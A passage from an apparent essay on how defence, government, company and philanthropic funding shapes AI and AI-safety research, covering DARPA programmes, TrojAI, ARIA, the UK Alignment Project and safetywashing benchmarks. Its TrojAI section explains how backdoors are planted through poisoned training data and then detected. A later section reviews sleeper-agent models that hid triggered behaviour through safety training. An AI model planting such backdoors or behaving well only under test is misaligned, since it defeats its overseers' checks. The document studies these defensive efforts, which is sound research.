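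The figures do not show whether researchers moved from basic to applied problems, but some probably did, because the supply of AI researchers could not have grown as quickly as the money. DARPA's spending on basic AI research rose from $21.6 million in 1984 to $44 million in 1987, then fell to $36 million in 1988, while civilian agencies nearly tripled theirs over those four years. DARPA's information sciences budget, which funded its basic AI research, later dropped from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

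Companies working for Strategic Computing had trouble meeting its most prominent milestones. In some cases the AI did not work well enough, and in others engineers could not fit it into a larger system. The programme's disappointments helped turn government interest in advanced computing towards other problems, such as weather modelling. However, a former DARPA director thought that a program for planning the movement of troops and supplies in the 1991 Gulf War had justified the agency's entire investment in AI.

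### A student at MIT

Philip Agre's experience at MIT suggests that these demands did not always reach the people doing the research. He finished his doctorate at the AI Laboratory in 1988, midway through Strategic Computing. He lived for five years on a fellowship from the Hertz Foundation, a private charity that supported research of military value, and later on ARPA money. The foundation required its fellows to attend speeches by Edward Teller, the physicist who championed the hydrogen bomb, but it knowingly supported students who opposed militarism. Agre spent much of his time reading philosophy and literary theory.

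Agre did not feel intellectually free, however. He came to think this was because AI researchers and their military sponsors both saw people and organizations as technical systems that made plans and carried them out. Researchers could choose their own problems because the usual ones, such as planning and vision, were easy for a funding agency to justify. When Agre tried to question the idea that people live by making plans, his colleagues asked him to build a program that worked better. He found that almost any program he built could still be described in the old vocabulary.

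Agre and a fellow student, David Chapman, built a program that played a video game by responding to events instead of following a plan. Their paper on it became well known, partly because it appeared as the military was becoming interested in robots that could cope with an unpredictable battlefield. Agre later wondered whether changes in military thinking had influenced his work without his knowing it, or had made his laboratory more willing to tolerate him, but he concluded that he could not tell.

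Agre's experience resembles what Forman meant by an illusion of autonomy, but it also fits Kevles's view that scientists controlled their intellectual programme. He blamed the field's habits more than its sponsors for narrowing his ideas, and the sponsors' money gave him time to question those habits. He was an unusual student at one of the most privileged laboratories in the country, so others may have had less freedom.

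### Shared tests and annual scores

After the dispute over Harpy, DARPA's managers and researchers agreed in advance on how to evaluate speech recognition. From the 1980s DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards held annual evaluations in which every group did the same task with the same test material. AT&T and the University of Cambridge took part along with DARPA's contractors. Participants quickly copied whatever worked best, and the successful methods soon reached commercial products. Critics thought that this narrowed the range of approaches and that DARPA had become less interested in basic research.

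Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 researchers about how natural language processing had changed. Senior academics remembered an early period of "patient money", when DARPA asked for neither deliverables nor a statement of work. They impressed one another with small demonstrations of things that no machine had done before. One of them said that the agency later demanded measurable progress every year, and attributed this to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001. However, the speech evaluations had begun well before then, and other interviewees named earlier managers.

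Annual scores can discourage work on a new method even if it is better in the long run. Suppose an established approach gets 80% of answers right and improves by one point a year, while a new one starts at 70% and improves by three points. The new approach needs five years to catch up and scores lower every year until then. Some of the interviewees thought funders had neglected neural networks, which learn from examples through many simple connected units, until about 2011 because they did not immediately do well in evaluations.

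Others strongly disagreed. They said shared tests had helped people exchange ideas and had exposed methods that researchers liked for their elegance but that did not work very well. The tests also let researchers compare results once the field had become too large for everyone to know each other. The number of researchers publishing at the main language-processing conferences and journals rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, so the field might have adopted some kind of scoring even without DARPA.

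The habit persisted even in research that DARPA did not fund. Many of the interviewees, particularly academics early or late in their careers, complained that reviewers now favoured a slightly higher score over an explanation of how a system worked. Such a preference shifts research away from fundamental questions, even though the subject is still language. However, the evidence is the recollections of a small group who often recommended one another for interview, and some were describing events from decades earlier.

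### What the Pentagon asks of basic researchers

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, examined what the Defense Department has asked for more recently. They narrowed 46,175 calls for proposals from a government database to 7,187 Defense Department documents from 2007 to 2023. They used software to search for particular words and to group calls with nearly identical titles, which let them follow the same funding scheme from year to year. A topic model sorted passages into themes according to the words that tend to appear together. These tools helped them find documents to read closely, and they did not try to measure how common each kind of call was.

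They found that the department steers even basic research towards military aims by indicating that it will rank proposals on their relevance to its priorities. In its 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, for example, the department asks for ambitious "blue sky" research and quotes its usual definition of basic research, including the condition about national security. It also hopes to gain revolutionary military capabilities and train students for the defence workforce. Under the scheme's neuroscience topic, the department wanted connections between brains and machines in 2016 to help people recover from head injuries, but by 2024 it wanted them to link soldiers with AI systems.

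Researchers also influence the Pentagon. Officials adopted the names of techniques soon after they became prominent in universities. In one social science scheme, they changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of a popular algorithm. The department did not always push researchers towards modern AI. In 2017 and 2018, some of its calls for basic research described deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, as cripplingly fragile, and several calls prohibited it. Officials did not generally treat it as promising for military problems until about 2020.

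In the calls, officials repeatedly praise a method and then ask researchers to fix what Widder and colleagues call "one small problem". In 2021, for instance, officials praised AI systems that had learned to play chess and Go but doubted that the same approach would work on practical problems. They had military reasons for asking why a method works in a game but fails elsewhere, but the question is a fundamental one. Ranking proposals by relevance can therefore lead to use-inspired basic research as well as applied work.

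Widder and colleagues read funding calls rather than awards or results, so they can show what officials wanted but not what scientists did. Some applicants may only have relabelled existing projects. Widder and colleagues also object to military funding on moral grounds. Whether the research changes matters less to that objection, because a scientist who changes nothing may still be helping the armed forces.

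### Spending since 2018

In 2018 DARPA announced that it would spend more than $2 billion over several years on AI that could adapt to new conditions and explain its results, as Monch's *Machines That "Understand and Reason in Context"* reported. DARPA's total budget request for the 2019 fiscal year was $3.4 billion (DARPA, 2018). The Defense Department requested $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, according to Widder and colleagues. That amount included development and testing, so it is not directly comparable with the research figures from the 1980s.

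The department's overall budget shifted from basic towards applied research in 2026. The totals do not separate AI from other fields, but if AI followed the general pattern, its researchers had more military money for applied projects and somewhat less for basic ones.

### Which view fits the history

The view that the terms of funding matter most explains the period after 1969 better than the other two. DARPA remained a military sponsor throughout, but researchers at the same laboratories felt much freer in the 1960s than they did later, when they had to submit reports and meet targets. The leading universities did not lose much money at first, so a shortage of funds cannot explain the difference. Their work before 1969 is also good evidence for Kevles's view, since a sponsor that wanted better military command paid for broad research into reasoning and language.

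DARPA's move towards applied research coincided with other changes in the field. Early AI researchers had made bold predictions that did not come true, and some of their students wanted to work on practical problems anyway. The National Research Council thought that DARPA's move both reflected these changes and encouraged them. No comparable group of AI laboratories kept the old funding terms, so nobody can say how much of the change would have happened without DARPA's move.

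Forman's view better explains why the laboratories accepted the new terms. DARPA supplied most of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s to the 1990s. Laboratories that had grown large on its long-term funding had few other sources of money when the agency began to expect quicker results.

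## AI safety research funded by defence, intelligence and other government programmes

For decades the armed forces funded AI research to get more capable machines. In the late 2010s, defence and intelligence agencies also began funding research on how such machines fail, and civilian agencies in Britain and the United States later did the same. Some of these programmes test equipment that soldiers may soon use, while others pay mathematicians to work on problems that may be years from any product.

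### Red teams and mathematicians at DARPA

DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, asks for tools that a "red team" can use to attack AI-controlled ground and air systems and find their weaknesses before an enemy does. DARPA argues that researchers have mostly demonstrated such attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the AI, so their results may not hold in a real operation. According to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*, the team will assess systems that could enter service within a few years. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models from the programme, which covers discriminative AI, the kind that classifies its inputs.

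Most of this work is purely applied research, which Stokes's table places in Edison's cell, although a team that explained why attacks that work in the laboratory fail outdoors would also gain general knowledge.

DARPA also seeks theoretical research through its Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme. The agency says no method exists for guaranteeing what an AI system can do, or when and why its abilities will fail. AIQ tests the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement, can provide such guarantees. According to NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, DARPA expects people with deep expertise in fields such as pure mathematics, theoretical computer science or statistics to lead the theoretical teams, while other teams evaluate AI models and test the theory at scale.

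SRI International, formerly the Stanford Research Institute, received one award in May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). The software company Kitware reports in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that it received $3.7 million to run the tests. After a year, the programme's manager, Patrick Shafto, reviewed its progress in a conference talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*. His abstract describes promising avenues towards guaranteed performance, but not a guarantee itself.

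SABER and AIQ have the same sponsor and a similar military purpose, so DARPA funding alone does not show whether a safety project is applied or fundamental. Two earlier DARPA programmes included both kinds of work. Explainable AI, which began in 2017, funded systems that could explain their outputs to users, and studies of whether those explanations helped. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) funded theory about why small changes to an image can fool a system, along with practical defences and a shared set of tests.

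Outside defence, the National Science Foundation and the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy set up Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023. It was a targeted call for fundamental research on how to build learning systems that engineers could show with confidence to be safe.

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended another DARPA-led programme, on interpretability, robustness and control (ways to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to), but named no budget for it. SABER and AIQ cover some of the same topics, but DARPA had opened both before the plan appeared. A newer DARPA programme, CLARA, aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning and requests open-source software, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. None of the three programmes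 is evidence that the government funded the recommendation.

### The terms compared

Three other programmes have published more about their terms or results. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, ran TrojAI, a competition to find hidden sabotage in AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, leads the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical proof. Safeguarded AI has two rows in the table because its theory and cybersecurity strands have different terms.

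The last column is a judgement based on what each agency asks for. A dash means that the rule is unknown.

| Programme | Who chooses the topic | Time scale | Deliverables | Publication | Main cell of Stokes's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | IARPA, which set a task for each round | Rounds from 2020 to 2024 | Programs that detect sabotage, and later methods of repair | Public data sets and scores, many papers | Edison's, with some work in Pasteur's |
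| SABER | DARPA | Systems that could enter service within a few years | Attack tools and a red team | — | Edison's |
| AIQ | DARPA sets the question | Awards from 2025 | Theory and methods of evaluation | — | Pasteur's |
| Alignment Project | Researchers, within a broad call | 6–24 months recommended | Papers, code, experiments or prototypes | Decided case by case | Pasteur's, with some work in Edison's |
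| Safeguarded AI, theory | ARIA sets the goal | Programme ends in 2027 | Formal languages and mathematical results | Open by default | Pasteur's |
| Safeguarded AI, cybersecurity | Teams, within ARIA's theme | Eight-week cycles | Software with machine-checked proofs | Some parts may stay private | Edison's |

### TrojAI's detection task

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) covers TrojAI from its announcement in February 2019 to its results. It was written by people who ran or worked on the programme, so they are not neutral, but they are frank about what failed.

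A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour, planted in an AI system, that only a particular trigger sets off. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but treats anyone with a certain kind of military patch as a civilian. An attacker can plant a trojan by adding mislabelled examples to the training data. In some experiments, as few as five examples in every 100,000 were enough. The system still passes ordinary tests because the testers do not know the trigger.

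IARPA asked its teams to determine whether a finished AI model contained a trojan, because many organizations buy or download models without seeing how they were trained. Searching the training data for poisoned examples was mostly outside the programme.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, worked with other test teams to produce clean and sabotaged models for each round. They released some for practice and kept others back for the test. A detector had to give each hidden model a probability of containing a trojan. One of the scores on NIST's public leaderboard was cross-entropy, which for a single model is:

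loss = −ln(probability the detector gave to the correct answer)

NIST scored each detector by its average loss, so lower scores were better. The loss is 0.11 when a detector gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, and 2.30 when it gives it 10%. A detector that answers "50%" every time scores 0.69. One that gives the correct answer 90% nine times out of ten, and 10% the other time, scores 0.33. Confident mistakes carry a heavy penalty, but a team gets no credit for explaining why its detector works.

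The first round, in June 2020, used models that classify images. Later rounds covered language tasks, object detection, game-playing agents and software that looks for malicious PDF files. Outsiders could also enter, but fewer did than Reese and colleagues had hoped.

### What TrojAI found

Four teams led the research. One of the two main methods that emerged, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, without running the model. It is fast and did best on small models when a team had similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a trojan were too faint to stand out.

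Trigger inversion starts with a behaviour and searches for a trigger that would cause it. In an early version called Neural Cleanse, a program takes each label the model can give and searches for a small pattern that would make the model apply that label to almost any picture. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, someone may have planted that pattern as a trigger. This takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

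Neither method solved the problem for large language models. A program can search for a trigger in a picture by gradually adjusting the colours, but in text it has to swap one word for another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-word sequences. The trigger may also be an abstract idea or a turn in a conversation instead of a specific sequence of words. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for these models.

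The timing of the rounds made this worse. OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in the same month that IARPA announced TrojAI, but the competition had no round for large language models until April 2024. The programme lacked a suitable large model whose weights researchers could inspect until Meta released LLaMA in 2023. By the time the programme could run such a round, the most important systems had become too large for its best tools.

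Much of what the teams built was therefore specific to the tests. A detector that worked on images often failed on language, and adapting even the general approach took a lot of work. The test teams also studied overfitting, in which a detector learns the quirks of the models it was trained on.

The more general finding came from models that nobody had sabotaged. Some had learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans. They make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from a sabotaged one, and some of the methods for finding planted triggers can also find them. This knowledge about how neural networks learn belongs in Pasteur's cell. The programme obtained it by analysing the models and detectors in more depth than the score alone required.

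In 2022 IARPA extended its goal from detecting trojans to removing them as well, because discarding an expensive model is often impractical. Reese and colleagues credit outside research by Shafi Goldwasser and others with showing that repair might avoid some of the difficulties of perfect detection. A sponsor with a fixed mission could therefore still respond to theory it had not commissioned. The repair methods reduced the danger but did not eliminate it, and defenders still cannot be certain that a repaired model is free of trojans.

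### Theory at ARIA, and the turn to cybersecurity

ARIA gave Safeguarded AI £59 million, and a substantial part of the programme is mathematics. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated statement of aims from May 2026, describes a search for a common language in which engineers and AI systems could model almost any machine. A power grid, for example, mixes software that works in discrete steps with continuous physics, unpredictable demand and perhaps a neural network as controller. Mathematicians usually describe these with different tools. Nora Ammann, the programme's director, compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, on which the database industry grew. The programme is betting on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics about how objects relate and combine.

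With such a language, engineers could attach certificates to a machine, which are mathematical objects that prove it will stay safe. A simple case is a heating system that starts at 30°C or below and must never pass 40°C. Each minute, it moves halfway towards 20°C:

next temperature = 20 + ½ × (temperature now − 20)

If the temperature is at most 30°C now, it will be at most 25°C in a minute, so it can never pass 30°C. The certificate is the condition "at most 30°C", which someone has to think of but anyone can check in one step. Writing a certificate by hand would be hopeless for a grid controlled by a neural network. Ammann wants AI to search for one and a small, trusted program to check it, so that nobody has to trust the AI.

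ARIA asked the theorists for precise definitions of the new mathematical languages and results about how models combine, and it did not rank their work on a leaderboard. This gives them room to work on hard problems, but it also makes failure harder to recognize. TrojAI's managers could report that their detectors did not work on large language models, but it can take years to learn whether engineers will use a mathematical language, even one that is elegant and correct.

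ARIA changed its plans before the theory had time to mature. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), the agency explained that commercial AI had advanced faster than it expected. It cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialized AI that could use the new tools, and moved the money to the tools. It then dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that the speed of progress had disproved an assumption behind the original plan, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind mathematical safeguards had become less likely.

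A later edition of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a new call for work that is much closer to a product. Teams build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a red team attacks the results.

ARIA left the theorists' contracts, funding and objectives unchanged, and the tooling budget, which includes theory, grew. ARIA cancelled the specialized machine learning work and the second round of projects on physical systems, but it let the first round continue. Ammann calls cybersecurity the initial focus and hopes to extend the work later to systems in areas such as energy and transport. The case is better evidence of a fast-moving technology shortening a sponsor's time horizon than of security driving out theory. A shorter horizon matters for theorists who will need new money when the programme ends in 2027.

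### The Alignment Project's terms and choices

AISI's Alignment Project offers researchers more choice of topic but fairly strict conditions. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the recommended length is 6 to 24 months. The grants are not meant to cover a full four-year doctorate. AISI pays monthly in arrears, subject to milestone reports, and researchers typically speak each month to a "research sponsor" at the institute. Researchers own what they invent, but the project can use it free of charge.

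A proposal must also pass a test of "actionability", which means that its results should be tangible and relevant to real needs. Yet UK AISI says it has no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term benefits. Its *Our priority research areas* lists topics roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical and invites ideas that are not on the list. This suggests that milestones and deliverables do not always push research towards applications.

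The winners include theorists seeking general understanding for a practical reason. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris on how rules, incentives and memory shape an AI system's behaviour. In another, the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. With existing optimizers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on. Silverstein helped to develop one whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards safer solutions.

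These awards show that AISI was willing to pay for theory on strict terms, but not how those terms will affect the work, because a theorist may adapt a project to its milestones after winning the grant. A change of direction is also hard to detect, as the optimizer project shows. Silverstein and a colleague developed the optimizer, and the grant will pay to test it at a larger scale and for a safety purpose. That could be a new line of research, or the next step she would have taken with any sponsor.

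Some of the £27 million is private money. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, or about 21%, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. It is also unclear how long the support will last. When AISI announced the awards, it expected to open another round in the summer of 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. The institute expects to offer other academic grants. Madsen and Nielsen found that British scientists tended to return to their old topics when thematic grants ended. Economists and physicists who came to AI safety for one grant may do the same.

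### Present faults and future systems

The main worry about security agencies as sponsors is that they will favour measurable faults in today's systems over open questions about future ones. SABER's exclusion of language models fits this worry, as do AISI's systemic safety grants. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes these as 20 awards of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and social systems that are adopting AI. This work may be useful, but it is unlikely to explain how a more capable system could acquire aims its designers never intended.

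TrojAI's testers could score the detectors because they had planted the trojans themselves and knew which models contained them. No one has such a record for a goal that a future system might develop by itself, so a method for detecting that goal can't be scored in the same way. If sponsors fund only problems where results can be checked against known answers, researchers will neglect the others, however important they are.

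Tests on today's systems can also miss cases that an AI system may find if it is searching for a way around a safeguard. A researcher quoted by UK AISI argues that provable guarantees suit situations where a solution must withstand this kind of "optimization pressure". A detector that catches 99 attacks out of 100 protects well against careless attackers, but much less well against one that can keep trying until it finds the hundredth.

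Defenders of concrete tests can point to the same programme. If each TrojAI team had chosen its own models, it could have reported a success and stopped there. The shared rounds showed that methods for images did not carry over to language. Theory needs testing too, because a proof applies to a mathematical model of a machine, and that model can be wrong. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over more of the proving, people will have to examine the specifications and assumptions with special care. She cites HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme that used a military test to find out whether the theory worked. Its software, which had proofs of correctness, held up when experts attacked real systems, including a helicopter with a crew.

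Research on planted faults can also bear on future systems. Reese and colleagues review experiments on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers trained to behave well until they saw a trigger, such as a prompt indicating that the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, and training against attacks sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better and so conceal it. These experiments are relevant to whether a future system could behave well only while people are testing it. The results suggest that such behaviour would be hard to remove if it arose, but they do not show how likely it is to arise, because the researchers planted it themselves.

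The other argument for government funding is that it pays for work nobody else would. UK AISI says it deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. The sums are also large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work and Transformer's main funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. ARIA's budget for Safeguarded AI was $79 million, though this was spread over several years and the programme's applications now focus on cybersecurity. These figures make it plausible that public money added research, at least where it brought in people from other fields. They are weaker evidence that it added research by specialists already working on AI safety, who may have put aside other projects to apply.

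### The missing comparison

Neither side has a control group to support its case. Reese and colleagues compare detectors with one another but don't compare TrojAI's researchers with similar people without IARPA funding, so their list of publications can't show whether the programme moved anyone towards applied work. DARPA's calls and the British agencies' lists of awards can't show it either. Many of the Alignment Project's grants could still be running in 2027.

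AISI could do better than this because it has records of the applicants it turned down. More than 800 people applied, 101 were shortlisted and 60 won. An analyst could compare the winners' papers from before and after the decision with those of the 41 who narrowly missed. Experts who did not know who had won could judge how fundamental the papers were. With so few people, the analyst could detect only a large effect.

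The comparison would also share a weakness with the Swedish study of targeted calls, in which rejected applicants moved towards the topic about as fast as winners. All shortlisted applicants worked with AISI staff to sharpen their proposals, including the practical aims, so the institute may also have influenced those it rejected. The roughly 700 applicants who were not shortlisted would be a better comparison group for measuring that influence, but reviewers had already judged their proposals weaker.

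## AI safety research funded by AI companies

OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money for Britain's Alignment Project, but a government institute ran the funding competition. AI companies have more control over the safety research they support directly. They employ safety researchers, give grants and fellowships to outsiders, and provide access to models or computing power.

### Staff, grants and access

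A company has the most direct influence over its own employees, because it sets their goals and can move them to other work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy, many of which need people from several departments. In Aghion and colleagues' model, a firm's owner uses this control to pursue profit. AI companies may have other motives too. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all wanted to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Delaney and colleagues could not tell how this would affect the choice of topics, and thought the companies might become more profit-driven as the stakes rose.

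A company that gives a professor a grant influences her mainly by choosing which proposals to fund. A fellowship may have a longer-lasting effect, because a young researcher who works with a company's staff learns their methods and may hope for a job there.

Company researchers often work with outsiders. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a count of papers at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, lists 42 safety papers that Google DeepMind led and 107 that its researchers worked on. It attributes the difference to company staff co-authoring and mentoring other people's projects. A company could steer outsiders toward its own interests this way, but an outsider may equally have chosen her topic first and then looked for a mentor who knew it.

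*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) traced direct funding for AI research in general through the acknowledgments in papers. At top AI conferences, the share of papers with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 9% in 2022, though public and non-profit institutions remained the main funders. Papers funded by Big Tech were also cited more often. If the same is true in AI safety, a company's choice of topics could influence researchers it has never funded.

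Only the developer of a closed model can see its internal workings, training data and usage records. Outside researchers who can only send the model questions can study its behaviour but not the computations behind it, and they will probably choose their topics accordingly. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports that academic partnerships with AI companies typically restrict access tightly and require the company's approval for publication. A company can therefore influence research it doesn't fund by deciding which questions outsiders can study.

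### What companies and universities publish

Delaney and colleagues, who worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, looked for every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and assigned each to one category. The conference count is more recent and includes 2,328 safety papers, but a language model classified them from their titles and abstracts.

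The table pairs the closest categories from the two counts. The conference shares are calculated from the numbers of papers.

| Company papers, 2022–2024 | Share of 80 | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Share of 2,328 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 39% | Alignment training and scalable oversight | 27% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 24% | Interpretability | 28% |
| Robustness | 13% | Adversarial robustness and red-teaming | 25% |
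| Safety evaluations | 11% | Dangerous-capability evaluations | 2% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1% | Model organisms | 0.2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | Multi-agent safety | 2% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0% | Control | 0.4% |

Research on human feedback uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train the model. Scalable oversight is the related problem of supervising a model whose work people can't easily judge. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it.

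The comparison is rough because the periods and definitions differ and some conference papers come from the same three companies. Those companies' researchers appear on at most 232 of the conference papers, or about a tenth, so the right-hand columns mostly cover work by other researchers. Interpretability research, which often seeks fundamental understanding, has a similar share in both counts. The companies published relatively more on human feedback and evaluations, both of which they need to release a product.

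Delaney and colleagues attribute this mix to three incentives: a safety topic may improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations, or make its models more useful. Training on human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little reason to study model organisms, interactions between AI systems, or systems that are safe by design. These subjects might therefore progress slowly without money from governments, philanthropists or universities. But model organisms and control are also very rare in the conference papers, so their absence from the company papers is weak evidence of commercial pressure.

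Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. They divided credit for joint papers according to each institution's share of the authors. On that basis, safety and reliability research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

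"Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" criticizes AI companies for studying models mainly before release and neglecting the harms that follow. In its keyword search, 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. Medical uses and misinformation account for most of that gap. Universities published 53 papers on each, while the companies published nine and eight. Without those subjects, the shares are about equal, at a little over 3%. Relative to their total output, companies published about twice as much as universities on hallucinations and other errors, which are a commercial problem for chatbot sellers.

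This criticism is almost the opposite of the Bowman committee's warning, since Strauss and colleagues want companies to do more research on practical problems. Some of the experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly questioned the reliance on interpretability because "detection is not prevention", and the index urged Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection. Neither report accuses companies of neglecting research into how models work. However, research done before release is not necessarily fundamental. For example, testing whether one unreleased model gives dangerous advice belongs in Edison's cell of Stokes's table.

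Strauss and colleagues also suggest that concern about existential risk, as well as commercial interest, drew companies towards studying models in isolation. If researchers already had that concern when they joined, the companies' distinctive mix of research partly reflects who joined them.

### Philanthropic money and the growth of the field

Philanthropists could fund research on subjects that companies have no reason to study. Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 of the conference papers, far more than the next philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund (10) and the Future of Life Institute (8). The post gives separate totals for funders and topics, which don't show whether philanthropic money supports more fundamental work. Its data are public, so someone could combine the two, but the result would still miss the preprints, reports and blog posts where researchers publish much of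 their AI safety work.

The same count makes it unlikely that companies and specialist philanthropists directly paid for most of the field's recent growth. The conferences accepted nine safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, before the third conference of the year had taken place. Five of the 2019 papers had a known link to a safety organization or funder on the post's list, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. The method misses some links, but probably not enough to reverse the trend.

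Companies may still have influenced the other papers. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. A doctoral student who wants her work to be read has good reason to build on the companies' research, even if she has a government scholarship, and funding records would not show this influence.

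### Whether "safety" scores measure safety

All these counts assume that papers classified as safety research are about safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined this assumption for benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a company can train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

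They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then calculated the weighted combination of results that best separated the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between them. This gave each model a single capability score. For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by safety and by capability and measured how well the rankings agreed. With no ties, the formula is:

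correlation = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on safety, the correlation is 0.9. In the results below, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 0.89 |
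| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −0.88 |

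Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely tracked models' general capability. These included benchmarks for human preferences and scalable oversight, which overlap with the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' map. Part of that category may therefore be research on making better products. More capable models also tended to do worse on some aspects of safety.

People are better off with a model that avoids misconceptions, even if that property correlates highly with capability. Some improvements may also be separate from capability, since a researcher could apply a new technique to one model and raise its TruthfulQA score without making it any better at mathematics. Ren and colleagues accept that a rule of comparing versions of the same model would help, but say researchers have often abandoned such rules once a benchmark became popular. Their correlations also come from models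 released by mid-2024 and may not hold for later ones.

Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons for safetywashing: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want good publicity, and applicants describe capabilities work as safety work to win grants. A philanthropist or government agency could encourage this relabelling by applicants as easily as a company could. The study did not measure how common any of the three is. It also concerns the distinction between safety and capabilities, which is different from that between basic and applied research. A study of how models learn to reason, for example, could be excellent basic research and still be mislabelled as safety research.

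Some later research by AI companies uses tests on which more capable models don't automatically score higher. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude, its language model, to train other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten types of alignment failure. The report cites sycophancy and jailbreaks as common failures that researchers can now measure. In Ren and colleagues' data, more capable models did not do better on either, so progress on them would be harder to dismiss as a by-product of greater capability. But a model trained specifically for a test may learn little beyond it.

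Outsiders also need enough information to check such claims. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a developer that claims its model refuses 99% of jailbreak attempts but has not published the attempts or the rules for scoring them. Without that information, nobody outside the company could tell whether the score correlated with capability.

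### Research on how a model thinks

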